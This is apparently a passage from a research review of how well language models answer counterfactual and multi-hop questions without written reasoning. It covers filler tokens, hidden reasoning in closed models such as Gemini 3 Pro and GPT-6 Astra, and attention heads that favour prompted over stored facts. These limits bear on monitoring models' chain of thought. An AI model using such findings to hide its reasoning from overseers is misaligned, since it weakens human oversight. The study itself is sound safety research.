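But CausalCoT changes what the model reads as well as what it writes. The prompt tells GPT-4o to think in terms of a causal graph and to treat the question formally. Those instructions could change the computation in its layers so that it reaches the right answer before writing any steps, and the steps contribute nothing to it. This is quite plausible for GPT-4o mini, which had been giving the same answer to almost every question and might have needed only those instructions to change that. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the CausalCoT instructions but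 requiring an immediate "yes" or "no".

The extra tokens may also have helped regardless of their content. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy in Brauer and colleagues' tests by more than CausalCoT raised GPT-4o's. CoIn's advantage over CausalCoT suggests that content matters, but the evidence would be stronger if the two methods produced equally long texts and used the same worked examples.

GPT-4o might also need written steps for only some questions, which an average over 1,200 questions can hide. For example, it might answer a question about a five-event chain without writing out steps but need them for a nine-event chain.

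GPT-4's accuracy on base-8 sums fell from 82% to 60% when it was asked to write out its steps. If it had only been writing down sums it had already worked out, its accuracy should have stayed near 82%, so the steps, or the sentence that asked for them, must have changed many of its answers. This is some evidence that GPT-4 was using its written steps.

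## Does writing help when the premise contradicts what the model has learned?

Writing out steps often raises a model's accuracy on questions whose premise contradicts what it has learned, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from falling back on that learning. In one experiment, GPT-4o did about as well as guessing even when it wrote out its steps. Small networks learned to answer such questions without written steps when their training included false premises from the start.

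Most of this evidence is direct, since the questions ask what follows from a premise that is false or describes something that didn't happen. But none of the questions requires abduction. They are difficult because the premise conflicts with what the model has learned.

### Setting one fact aside and keeping the rest

To answer the Eiffel Tower question, in which Paris is in Italy, a model must set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin and colleagues call these two demands contextual override and selective retrieval. They call it context-ignoring when a model answers "France" despite the premise. Context-overfitting is their term for relying too much on the premise, such as by answering "Canada" because the premise put New York there.

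Written steps might help a model retrieve facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored but can't produce immediately. In its example, a model can complete a Wikipedia sentence about the first gig by the band Oasis but fails when asked where the gig took place. Writing about the band's early days in Manchester can help it recall the answer. This evidence is indirect because the paper uses ordinary factual questions. With a counterfactual question, a model that writes "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would similarly have the fact it needs in the text alongside the counterfactual premise.

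But recall can also bring back the fact the model is supposed to set aside. If the model writes "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of France", its own text contains the wrong answer.

Conversely, text that argues for the premise can lead a model to follow it even when the question calls for stored knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) gave models passages that contradicted their stored knowledge, some with explanations that made the contradiction more convincing. The explanations improved performance when the task was to follow the passage and reduced it when the right answer depended on stored knowledge. The explanations were part of the prompt, so we don't know whether a model's own explanations would have the same effect.

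### GPT-4o with four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues told GPT-4o to assume that one event causes another, then asked it a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. The premise either reinforced or contradicted what the model knew, added something new, or was irrelevant. They tried a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%.

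| Premise | Example | Chain-of-thought | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | Above 95 | Nearly 100 |
| Adds | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 80 | 85 |
| Contradicts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50 | 75 |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | 75 | 90 |

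The chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points over the direct prompt, both when the premise reinforced its knowledge (from about 85%) and when the premise was irrelevant (from about 65%). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, showed similar trends, except that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy when the premise was irrelevant. A later version of the study adds GPT-5 (Thinking), a model that reasons before it answers, and still describes conflicting premises as the main weakness of production models.

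GPT-4o could have scored near 50% without guessing. If every contradictory premise reverses the right answer, a model would score close to 0% by always ignoring the premise and close to 100% by always following it. Yamin and colleagues describe answers that switched between the stored fact and the premise, which would produce a score of about 50%, as guessing would.

The two prompts also differ in that the direct prompt ends with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", and the chain-of-thought prompt doesn't. This matters because every question requires some extrapolation. For example, the premise about deserts doesn't mention cacti. A model that takes "logically causes" strictly could answer "no" because the prompt doesn't state the link, and a request to think step by step may encourage that strict reading.

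The direct prompt is also a problem because it asks for an answer "given this statement". GPT-4o has surely learned that excessive rain causes flooding. When it gets such questions wrong after an irrelevant premise about fatty food, it may be answering whether the flooding follows from the premise. So neither the ten-point gains nor the poor result with contradictory premises can be attributed to writing alone. A fair comparison would use the same instructions in both prompts and change only whether the model writes steps.

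### Are the expected answers clear-cut?

Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. Yamin and colleagues had a language model generate chains of events, using prompts that asked for an ordinary effect (cancer causes death), the opposite of the normal effect (cancer causes longer life) or a strange effect (rain causes people to eat more chocolate). The chain then continued with ordinary effects. The expected answer appears to follow from the chain, so if rain expands deserts and deserts favour cacti, rain promotes cactus growth.

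However, an event can affect an outcome in more than one way. Excessive rain might expand the desert and still rot the roots of the cacti. The premise changes only one causal link, and the model is supposed to keep its other knowledge, so it could follow the task correctly and still answer "no". Writing out steps makes this more likely, because a model that lists the effects of rain has more chances to consider root rot.

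The expected answers are less open to dispute when the premise is irrelevant, since excessive rain causes flooding whatever fatty food does. When the premise is contradictory, GPT-4o probably reasons better than an accuracy near 50% suggests, but it is hard to say how much better without knowing how often people give the expected answer.

### What small transformers learn

Yamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training small transformers on invented facts, where every question has a definite answer. Each fact links two entities by a relation. The transformers first learned to combine pairs of facts, and were more than 99% accurate on combinations held back from training. The researchers then fine-tuned them to answer similar questions under a false premise without writing out any steps.

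The three kinds of question differ in which step the premise changes. For example, finding the Eiffel Tower's country takes two steps, from the tower to Paris and from Paris to France. A premise that puts the tower in Rome changes the first step, so the network has to retrieve Rome's country. A premise that puts Paris in Italy changes the second step, so the answer is already in the premise. A premise about New York changes neither step. The training data contained equal numbers of each kind.

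The networks quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second step, but it fails when the premise is irrelevant, and accuracy on irrelevant premises stayed low throughout. The networks could combine the premise with stored facts but didn't learn when to ignore it. This is context-overfitting, whereas the production models mostly relied too much on their stored facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest this may be because companies train production models heavily for factual accuracy.

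Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. When the fine-tuning data contained only irrelevant premises, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy on them, so the new question format wasn't the obstacle. Networks that had to write out the intermediate entities and relations before answering reached 100% accuracy, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't always destroy stored facts.

But the questions in that second experiment were factual, so we can't tell from it whether written steps would have fixed the failure on counterfactual questions. They might well have, because once a network has written "Eiffel Tower, Paris", it can decide whether a premise is relevant by checking whether the premise mentions Paris. To answer directly, it has to retrieve Paris and make that comparison inside its layers. Fine-tuning the same networks to write the intermediate entity under a false premise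 would test this.

The networks could learn to answer counterfactual questions without written steps. When Yamin and colleagues added counterfactual examples for 20% of the links to the original training data, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds of question. The networks learned faster when a special token marked the counterfactual examples. However, they learned ordinary facts more slowly.

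This is good evidence that a transformer can override one fact and keep the others in a single pass, at least for two-step questions about invented facts. The same kind of network succeeded with different training, so the failure after fine-tuning came from how the networks had learned.

### Logic in false worlds

Questions with false premises also have definite answers in logic puzzles. Suppose that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and suppose that some aircraft are not planes. Are there any cars that aren't vehicles? The answer must be yes, even though this is false in the real world. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, report that a small reasoning model repeatedly answered "no". When they swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which makes the conclusion true in the real world, the model answered "yes".

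Psychologists call it belief bias when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same bias in language models.

Joishy and colleagues built CounterLogic, a benchmark of 1,800 questions covering nine forms of argument, and tested 11 models on it and five other datasets. The prompt told the models to consider only whether the conclusion followed, but on valid arguments they averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it didn't.

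That 14-point gap depends heavily on the dataset. It averages 27 points on a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) but only about 4 on CounterLogic itself. For four of the datasets, language models judged which conclusions were believable, so the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

The gap didn't grow when Joishy and colleagues lengthened the arguments with extra steps, as it should have if the models had been running out of layers. Negation mattered much more, with gaps of over 30 points on two forms of argument that use it.

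Joishy and colleagues call their standard prompt chain-of-thought, but it asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" and explain its reasoning step by step. A model that follows that order answers before it writes any reasoning, so the explanation can't affect the answer. The gap may therefore partly reflect answers given without prior written reasoning.

Models trained to reason before they answer avoid this problem. DeepSeek made one of them, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows both models' scores, in per cent, on valid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

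| Dataset | Llama 3.3, believable | Llama 3.3, unbelievable | R1-Distill, believable | R1-Distill, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 95.8 | 65.9 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| CounterLogic | 83.2 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| FOLIO (multi-step stories) | 91.4 | 64.3 | 94.6 | 79.3 |
| LogicBench | 78.4 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 77.2 |

On syllogisms, the gap almost disappears in the reasoning model, as we would expect if reasoning first reduces the influence of a model's beliefs on its answer. But the additional training also changed the model's weights, so the model might have learned to separate logic from belief inside its layers.

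Other models show that training for written reasoning isn't always enough. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a 28-point gap in Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, compared with 1.4 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, had a 7.5-point gap.

Joishy and colleagues also compared prompts with and without chain-of-thought on syllogisms, including a version that replaced words like "cat" with random strings like "nsjf". Chain-of-thought consistently raised accuracy but did not remove the influence of the models' beliefs. With either prompt, the models did best on believable conclusions, worse on nonsense ones, and worst on unbelievable ones.

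### Flagging the conflict first

To reduce that influence, Joishy and colleagues devised Flag & Reason (FaR). The experimenter first asks whether the conclusion is factually correct, and the model answers only "Yes" or "No". In the next turn, the experimenter gives the premises and asks whether the conclusion follows. On average across all models and datasets, FaR halved the gap to 7 points and raised accuracy by 4 points.

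Written reasoning helped GPT-4o most, raising its accuracy on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions from 76.1% to 99.8%. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on syllogisms overall fell from 95.5% to 84.1%, and the R1-Distill model's fell slightly.

The flag is only one word, so the model doesn't work through the argument in it. Joishy and colleagues think the flag helps the model separate what it knows from what the premises imply. When they put both questions into one prompt, the benefit disappeared, and they take this as support for their explanation. But a separate turn also gives the model a finished answer to the factual question before it sees the premises, which could make it clearer that the second question is about something else. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question in the first turn would help show whether the flag itself matters.

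In FaR, adding a single word before the reasoning sometimes improved accuracy by more than 20 points, so a model that fails with an ordinary prompt may already be able to do the logic.

### Policies with surprising effects

The next study looks at conflicts between research findings and what most people would expect. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) took 40 findings from economics and social science and asked models what would have happened without the policy or event studied. In one case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness went up, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price.

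The study tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 cases, using five prompts and ten repetitions, for a total of 8,000 trials. In 14 cases, the model only had to answer "yes" or "no", and the right answer was always "no". The other 26 asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly. The findings were obvious in 13 of these, ambiguous in 5 and counter-intuitive in 8. The table shows accuracy on these 26 cases, averaged over the four models.

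| Prompt | All 26 cases | 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Model told it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Structured list of mechanisms and confounders | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Claim that some analysts saw no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Chain-of-thought helped on both kinds of case, adding 26.7 points over the plain question on the obvious ones and 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. The study calls this difference a "CoT paradox". Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because chain-of-thought removed nearly half of the errors on the counter-intuitive cases and about nine tenths on the obvious ones.

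He's explanation is that a model's first intuition anchors its reasoning, so the later steps only partly correct it.

If that were so, the models would be less accurate on counter-intuitive cases when they answer at once. But with the plain question, they got 70% of those cases right, almost the same as the 72% for all 26 cases.

The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. Smaller classes in Tennessee raised test scores, so without them scores would have decreased. A model that knows this finding but misses the "not" in the question will answer "increase". In the daycare case, fines increased lateness, so without them lateness would have decreased. A model that wrongly believes fines deter lateness, and also misses the "not", will answer "decrease" and be right by accident. If writing out steps prevents models from missing the "not", it will fix errors on obvious cases but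 also remove some accidentally correct answers on counter-intuitive ones, so the gain there will be smaller.

There are other reasons for caution about the difference between the two gains. The difference rests on only eight counter-intuitive cases, and repeating each one many times doesn't make up for the small number. Three people who judged the cases independently agreed only modestly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases also varied widely between models. Averaged over the five prompts, GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of them right and GPT-4.1 got 43.2%.

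The questions are worded as counterfactuals, but answering them requires only the direction of a causal effect. A model can recall the published finding and reverse its direction, without inferring anything hidden about a particular parent or daycare centre. The 13.8-point gain is therefore evidence that writing helps models use a finding that conflicts with common expectations, but it isn't evidence about abduction.

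### Does the text repeat the belief, or does the failure come first?

When a model writes out steps and still answers with a stored fact instead of following the premise, it may have written down the stored fact and then relied on it. Or the stored fact may have overridden the premise inside the model's layers before the model wrote anything. This is possible because some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) favour stored facts and others favour facts in the prompt.

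An older experiment shows how a model's learned belief can appear in its written reasoning. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, gave a GPT-3.5 model 100 science questions with supporting facts, but replaced the correct answer in those facts with a wrong option, which became the expected answer. The model, which always wrote out its steps, gave the new answer 75% of the time and the original one 20% of the time. Whenever it gave the original answer, it had written the true fact, which was no longer in the prompt, and reasoned correctly from it.

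*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in syllogisms. Step-by-step reasoning often had the same belief bias as direct answers and justified whichever conclusion was plausible.

These transcripts fit both explanations. A model already set to give the stored answer would probably write the stored fact too, and its description of the conflict might not be accurate. Joishy and colleagues found that, without FaR, recalled facts and expressions of uncertainty strongly influenced the rest of the reasoning. But their method measures how a sentence affects later sentences, so it doesn't establish that the sentence affects the answer.

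Switching written reasoning on and off in the same model gives better evidence that a failure can arise before the model writes its reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with three Claude models and Qwen3 32B, though the evidence is indirect because the task was to judge sources, not to answer counterfactual questions. With or without written reasoning, a plausible-sounding method swayed the models even when the numbers made no sense. The weakness evidently doesn't depend on written reasoning, which didn't correct it either. Reasoning did change how strongly some models responded to the way a source presented itself.

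The policy results suggest that the outcome isn't always settled before the model starts writing. With chain-of-thought, the four models corrected many answers that they got wrong when asked the plain question, including some on counter-intuitive cases. They wouldn't have improved if they had only been justifying their first answers.

Both explanations can be true of the same answer. The stored fact may override the premise inside the model's layers, so the model writes that fact down, and the later steps may then depend on what it wrote. This seems the most likely account of Zhang's 20 failures, though the transcripts alone can't confirm it.

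An experimenter could test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by editing it. Suppose the prompt states that cnidarians include spiders, but the model writes "cnidarians include jellyfish" and answers "jellyfish". The experimenter then changes the written "jellyfish" to "spiders". If the model now answers "spiders", the written fact was influencing the answer, even if the mistake began earlier. If it still answers "jellyfish" without restating the true fact, the stored belief is influencing the answer other than through the text.

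## How far do current models get when they must answer at once?

The best models of late 2025 could combine two stored facts without written reasoning a little over half the time, and three about a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems able to combine four or five. This evidence bears only indirectly on counterfactual questions, because the test questions concern real facts or plain sums, with no false premise and nothing hidden to infer.

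Writing out steps makes little difference to how well models answer many questions. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2025) reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that written reasoning gave large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with written reasoning unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. A useful test of silent reasoning therefore needs questions that take several steps in a fixed order.

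### Chains of facts

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to retrieve the age, 86, and then the element with that atomic number, radon. Researchers call each retrieval a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

A two-hop question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A right answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops, because the start and end of the chain, here Johansson and the country, may have appeared together in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excludes questions where this might have happened.

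Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, made such shortcuts unlikely by using numbers to link unrelated facts. One of his questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. He also tried to avoid stock phrases that would let a model skip a step. For example, "17th US president" appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that asking for that president's birthday is nearly a one-hop question.

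The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the models. "Filler" means the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. One of the three-hop questions that Gemini got right was about the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state to join, and its flower is the goldenrod.

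A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in text. But Greenblatt doesn't say whether the check on single hops allowed written reasoning. If it did, Opus 4.5 may have known some of the facts but been unable to produce them immediately. Scores also changed on two-hop questions about better-known facts, where Opus 4 got 52% instead of 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 53% instead of 60%.

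The main difficulty seems to be the number of steps in sequence, and not the number of facts. Greenblatt also asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. A model can retrieve those two facts at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right answer in all 128 attempts. On a whole set of similar sums, they scored 86% and 89%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, they scored 7% and 36%. That version adds only one retrieval, but the model can't start it until it has the sum. (The second set left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but these were about as hard as the other facts.)

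### Why meaningless text helps

Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions by 14 points, which would have been surprising a few years earlier. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no benefit in older models, and neither did Lanham and colleagues.

Newer models answer more accurately when the prompt includes filler text or repeats the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and required an immediate answer. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. Rows of dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about as well as the numbers. GPT-4 scored about 17% with or without these additions. The earliest model with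 a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt repeated the problem.

Mentioning filler in the prompt might itself have raised the score, so Greenblatt also told Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then left it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. With filler but no explanation of it, the model scored 50.4%, so the gain evidently came from the extra positions.

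Filler can also lower accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated instead. A researcher who tried only filler would have concluded that extra positions don't help Gemini on these problems.

A row of filler numbers gives the model hundreds more positions at which to retrieve facts and combine them, so it may be able to make several attempts in parallel. This may be why filler helps with a chain of facts, even though it can't feed an intermediate result back into the model as written steps can. Repeating the question also lets its early words draw on the whole question. The first time through, the model processes "What element has atomic number" before it reaches Tesla's name, but in the second copy it can use the name when processing those words. That advantage can't fully explain why repetition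 helps, since filler helped the strongest Claude models about as much.

Extra positions can therefore improve an answer without any stated reasoning, but filler gave only a small part of the improvement that written reasoning can give. With filler, Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly, while Opus 4.5 got nearly everything right when it reasoned in text.

Of these tests, the arithmetic problems most resemble a full counterfactual with stated numbers. Each had five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. Answering immediately, Opus 4.5 got about 46% of them right, and 60% when the prompt stated the problem ten times. The question about y = 2x + u takes only four operations, so at least the arithmetic should be easy for such a model.

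The caterer's problem takes eight operations if the model first works out the hidden service fee. But every charge is per tray, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer of $648.78 in two operations. If a model got it right immediately, we couldn't conclude that it had inferred the fee.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

To separate chaining from recall, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible answer, such as the winner of the physics Nobel for each year. The model could then match entries across tables instead of recalling facts. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. So it can follow a chain of three steps without written reasoning. Its much lower scores without the tables suggest that the hard part is retrieving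 a stored fact in the middle of a chain.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) show how much a model's success depends on where the facts come from. They invented characters and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on facts about them. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the combined question is in which city Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included answers to the combined question, both directly and in steps. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts.

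The models answered most of the 243 new questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they recalled each separate fact perfectly. Other arrangements, tested on Llama 3 8B, gave better results:

| Source of the two facts | Direct answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | At chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
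| The prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the original training | About 20% correct |

The last arrangement gives the best evidence that the model can chain remembered facts without writing out its reasoning. For example, the model learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and already knew who created Scala. It knew facts of the second kind only about 65% of the time, so the 20% of questions it answered correctly is nearly a third of those it could have been expected to answer. The same-document result is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to associate Russ with Showing.

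The order of the layers can't fully explain the complete failure with separate documents. If the model stores Russ's marriage in a higher layer than Hay's birthplace, it finds Hay's name too late to look up where she was born. But this should cause only some of the failures, because chance alone should put the facts in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into lower layers and the second into higher ones, and the model still failed.

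They suspect that the model fails because the name linking the two facts plays two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" from the first fact and to respond to "Hay" from the second. The activations that lead it to print the name may not be the ones that bring up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name solves this because the model then reads it as input. This explanation is speculative, and the same mismatch should arise with Scala. Perhaps Scala differs because it had already appeared in both roles many times in the original training, while Hay was new.

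### One false fact and one recalled fact

The Eiffel Tower question, which supposes that Paris is in Italy, falls between Greenblatt's two kinds of test because the model recalls one fact and the prompt supplies the other. A recent model should therefore answer it immediately more often than it does an ordinary two-hop question, especially since the recalled fact is well known.

If the premise moves the tower to Rome instead, the question should be easier still, because the model only has to recall Rome's country.

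However, neither study tested prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored, and that conflict may be the harder part. A memorised link between the Eiffel Tower and France is a shortcut to the right answer in an ordinary factual question, but it leads to the wrong answer under either of these premises. A model could still get "Italy" by copying it from the premise about Paris, as Yamin and colleagues' small networks learned to do.

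A good direct-answer test would therefore ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in under three different premises: that Paris is in Italy, that the tower is in Rome, and that New York is in Canada. The right answers are Italy, Italy and France. A model that always gives the stored fact would get only the last one right, and a model that always copies the place in the premise would get only the first. Adding filler to the same questions would show whether any failures came from having too few token positions.

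### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 questions, many of which he made up for the test. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were correct.

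| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

All four versions have the same answer, so the decline must come from the added steps. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the study unsystematic, and each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts at a single question.

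*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a broader test, on 37 benchmarks. When the prompt supplied the facts to look up, Astra followed chains of up to ten hops without error. It solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems, and filler raised its score by up to 12 points. It also scored 100% on a benchmark labelled "causal reasoning", but the post gives no sample questions, so this can't count as a result on counterfactuals.

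The post estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can do half of the tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because Astra scored nearly perfectly on so many of the benchmarks. To get a usable estimate, the post adds ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumes that Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate for questions with short answers was 2.5 hours. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps a model can take. Subramani points out that Astra fails some chains that a person who knew the facts could complete in under two minutes.

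Astra may also do more computation before each token than earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, which runs the activations through some layers more than once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) traces this claim to the news site The Information. If the claim is right, Astra can take more sequential steps to produce an immediate answer than its number of separate layers suggests, so its scores are hard to compare with those of earlier models.

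The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that looping just adds hidden computation, as extra ordinary layers would. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than extra layers with chains of facts, because each loop lets the model retrieve again from what its lower layers store. If the model finds Hay's name at a high layer, it can retrieve her birthplace from a lower one on the next loop. Extra ordinary layers would help only if they also stored her birthplace. This explanation fits Astra's results, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it without access to the model's internals.

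### Checking that a closed model wrote nothing

Researchers can run an open model such as Llama 3 8B themselves and see every token it generates. A company that runs a closed model can have it write reasoning that users never see, so an answer that seems immediate may have come after written reasoning.

Google doesn't let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's response himself, which made the model more likely to go straight to the answer. He also put 20 solved examples in the prompt and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, so Gemini may still have reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on.

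He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores. He had limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit barely changed the results. Gemini was also near chance on four-hop questions, where a few hidden notes should have helped a lot. The workaround may even have lowered its scores, because the prompt differs from the model's normal use.

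In one question, Gemini had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). When the software always picked the most probable token, Gemini consistently wrote reasoning first, so those answers couldn't be used to test immediate answers. When the software picked tokens more randomly, Gemini answered immediately and was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

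For Astra, both tests relied on OpenAI's own count of reasoning tokens, which was zero for every sample. Subramani adds that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be odd if it had been writing out hidden steps. This is a good argument against long hidden reasoning, but Astra could still have written a few hidden words on some questions. The results from open models don't have this problem, so although Llama 3 8B's score of 20% is far below those of Gemini and Astra, it is more reliable evidence that a language model can combine two facts without writing anything.

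## What happens inside a model that answers a hypothetical question without writing?

When a model answers a hypothetical question without writing out any steps, researchers have to examine its hidden activations to see how it reached the answer. In small and mid-sized models, they have found attention heads that help determine whether the answer comes from a false premise or a stored fact. In Claude models, they have found intermediate concepts that the model never writes, and have changed the answer by swapping one of these concepts for another.

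Questions with false premises provide direct evidence, but a model can answer them by copying a word from the prompt. The questions given to Claude take several steps but don't ask it to suppose anything, so the evidence from them is indirect.

### When the premise contradicts a stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether "Google" or "Apple" was the more likely next word. All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model got right without the false sentence. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, ranked the false answer from the prompt higher 96% of the time. Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so about 70% of the time.

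The logit lens, which scores every possible next word from a middle layer's activations as if they had come from the last layer, showed where "Google" overtakes "Apple". In GPT-2's lower layers, the stored fact was strongest at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone") and the false one at the word that stated it ("Google"). Attention then carried both to the end of the prompt, where the false one scored higher after the fifth layer.

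A few heads produced most of this effect. Several in layers 7, 9 and 10 raised the score of the false fact, while two others, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the total effect in the opposite direction. These two heads mainly attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to that word by five, GPT-2 gave the stored fact the higher score in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

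These heads seem to suppress copying from the prompt in general, whether the copied fact is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress only false statements by putting the true fact in the prompt. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, increasing their attention should not have lowered accuracy. But multiplying it by five lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten lowered accuracy to below 70%. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten times the attention, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also".

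Strengthening the heads also improved recall less than it would seem from the 50% figure. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Apple A5" does in a question about who developed that chip. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the stored fact in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. GPT-2 apparently often copied another word when the heads stopped it from copying the first. Pythia depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, the change raised its use of stored facts from about 30% to about 40%.

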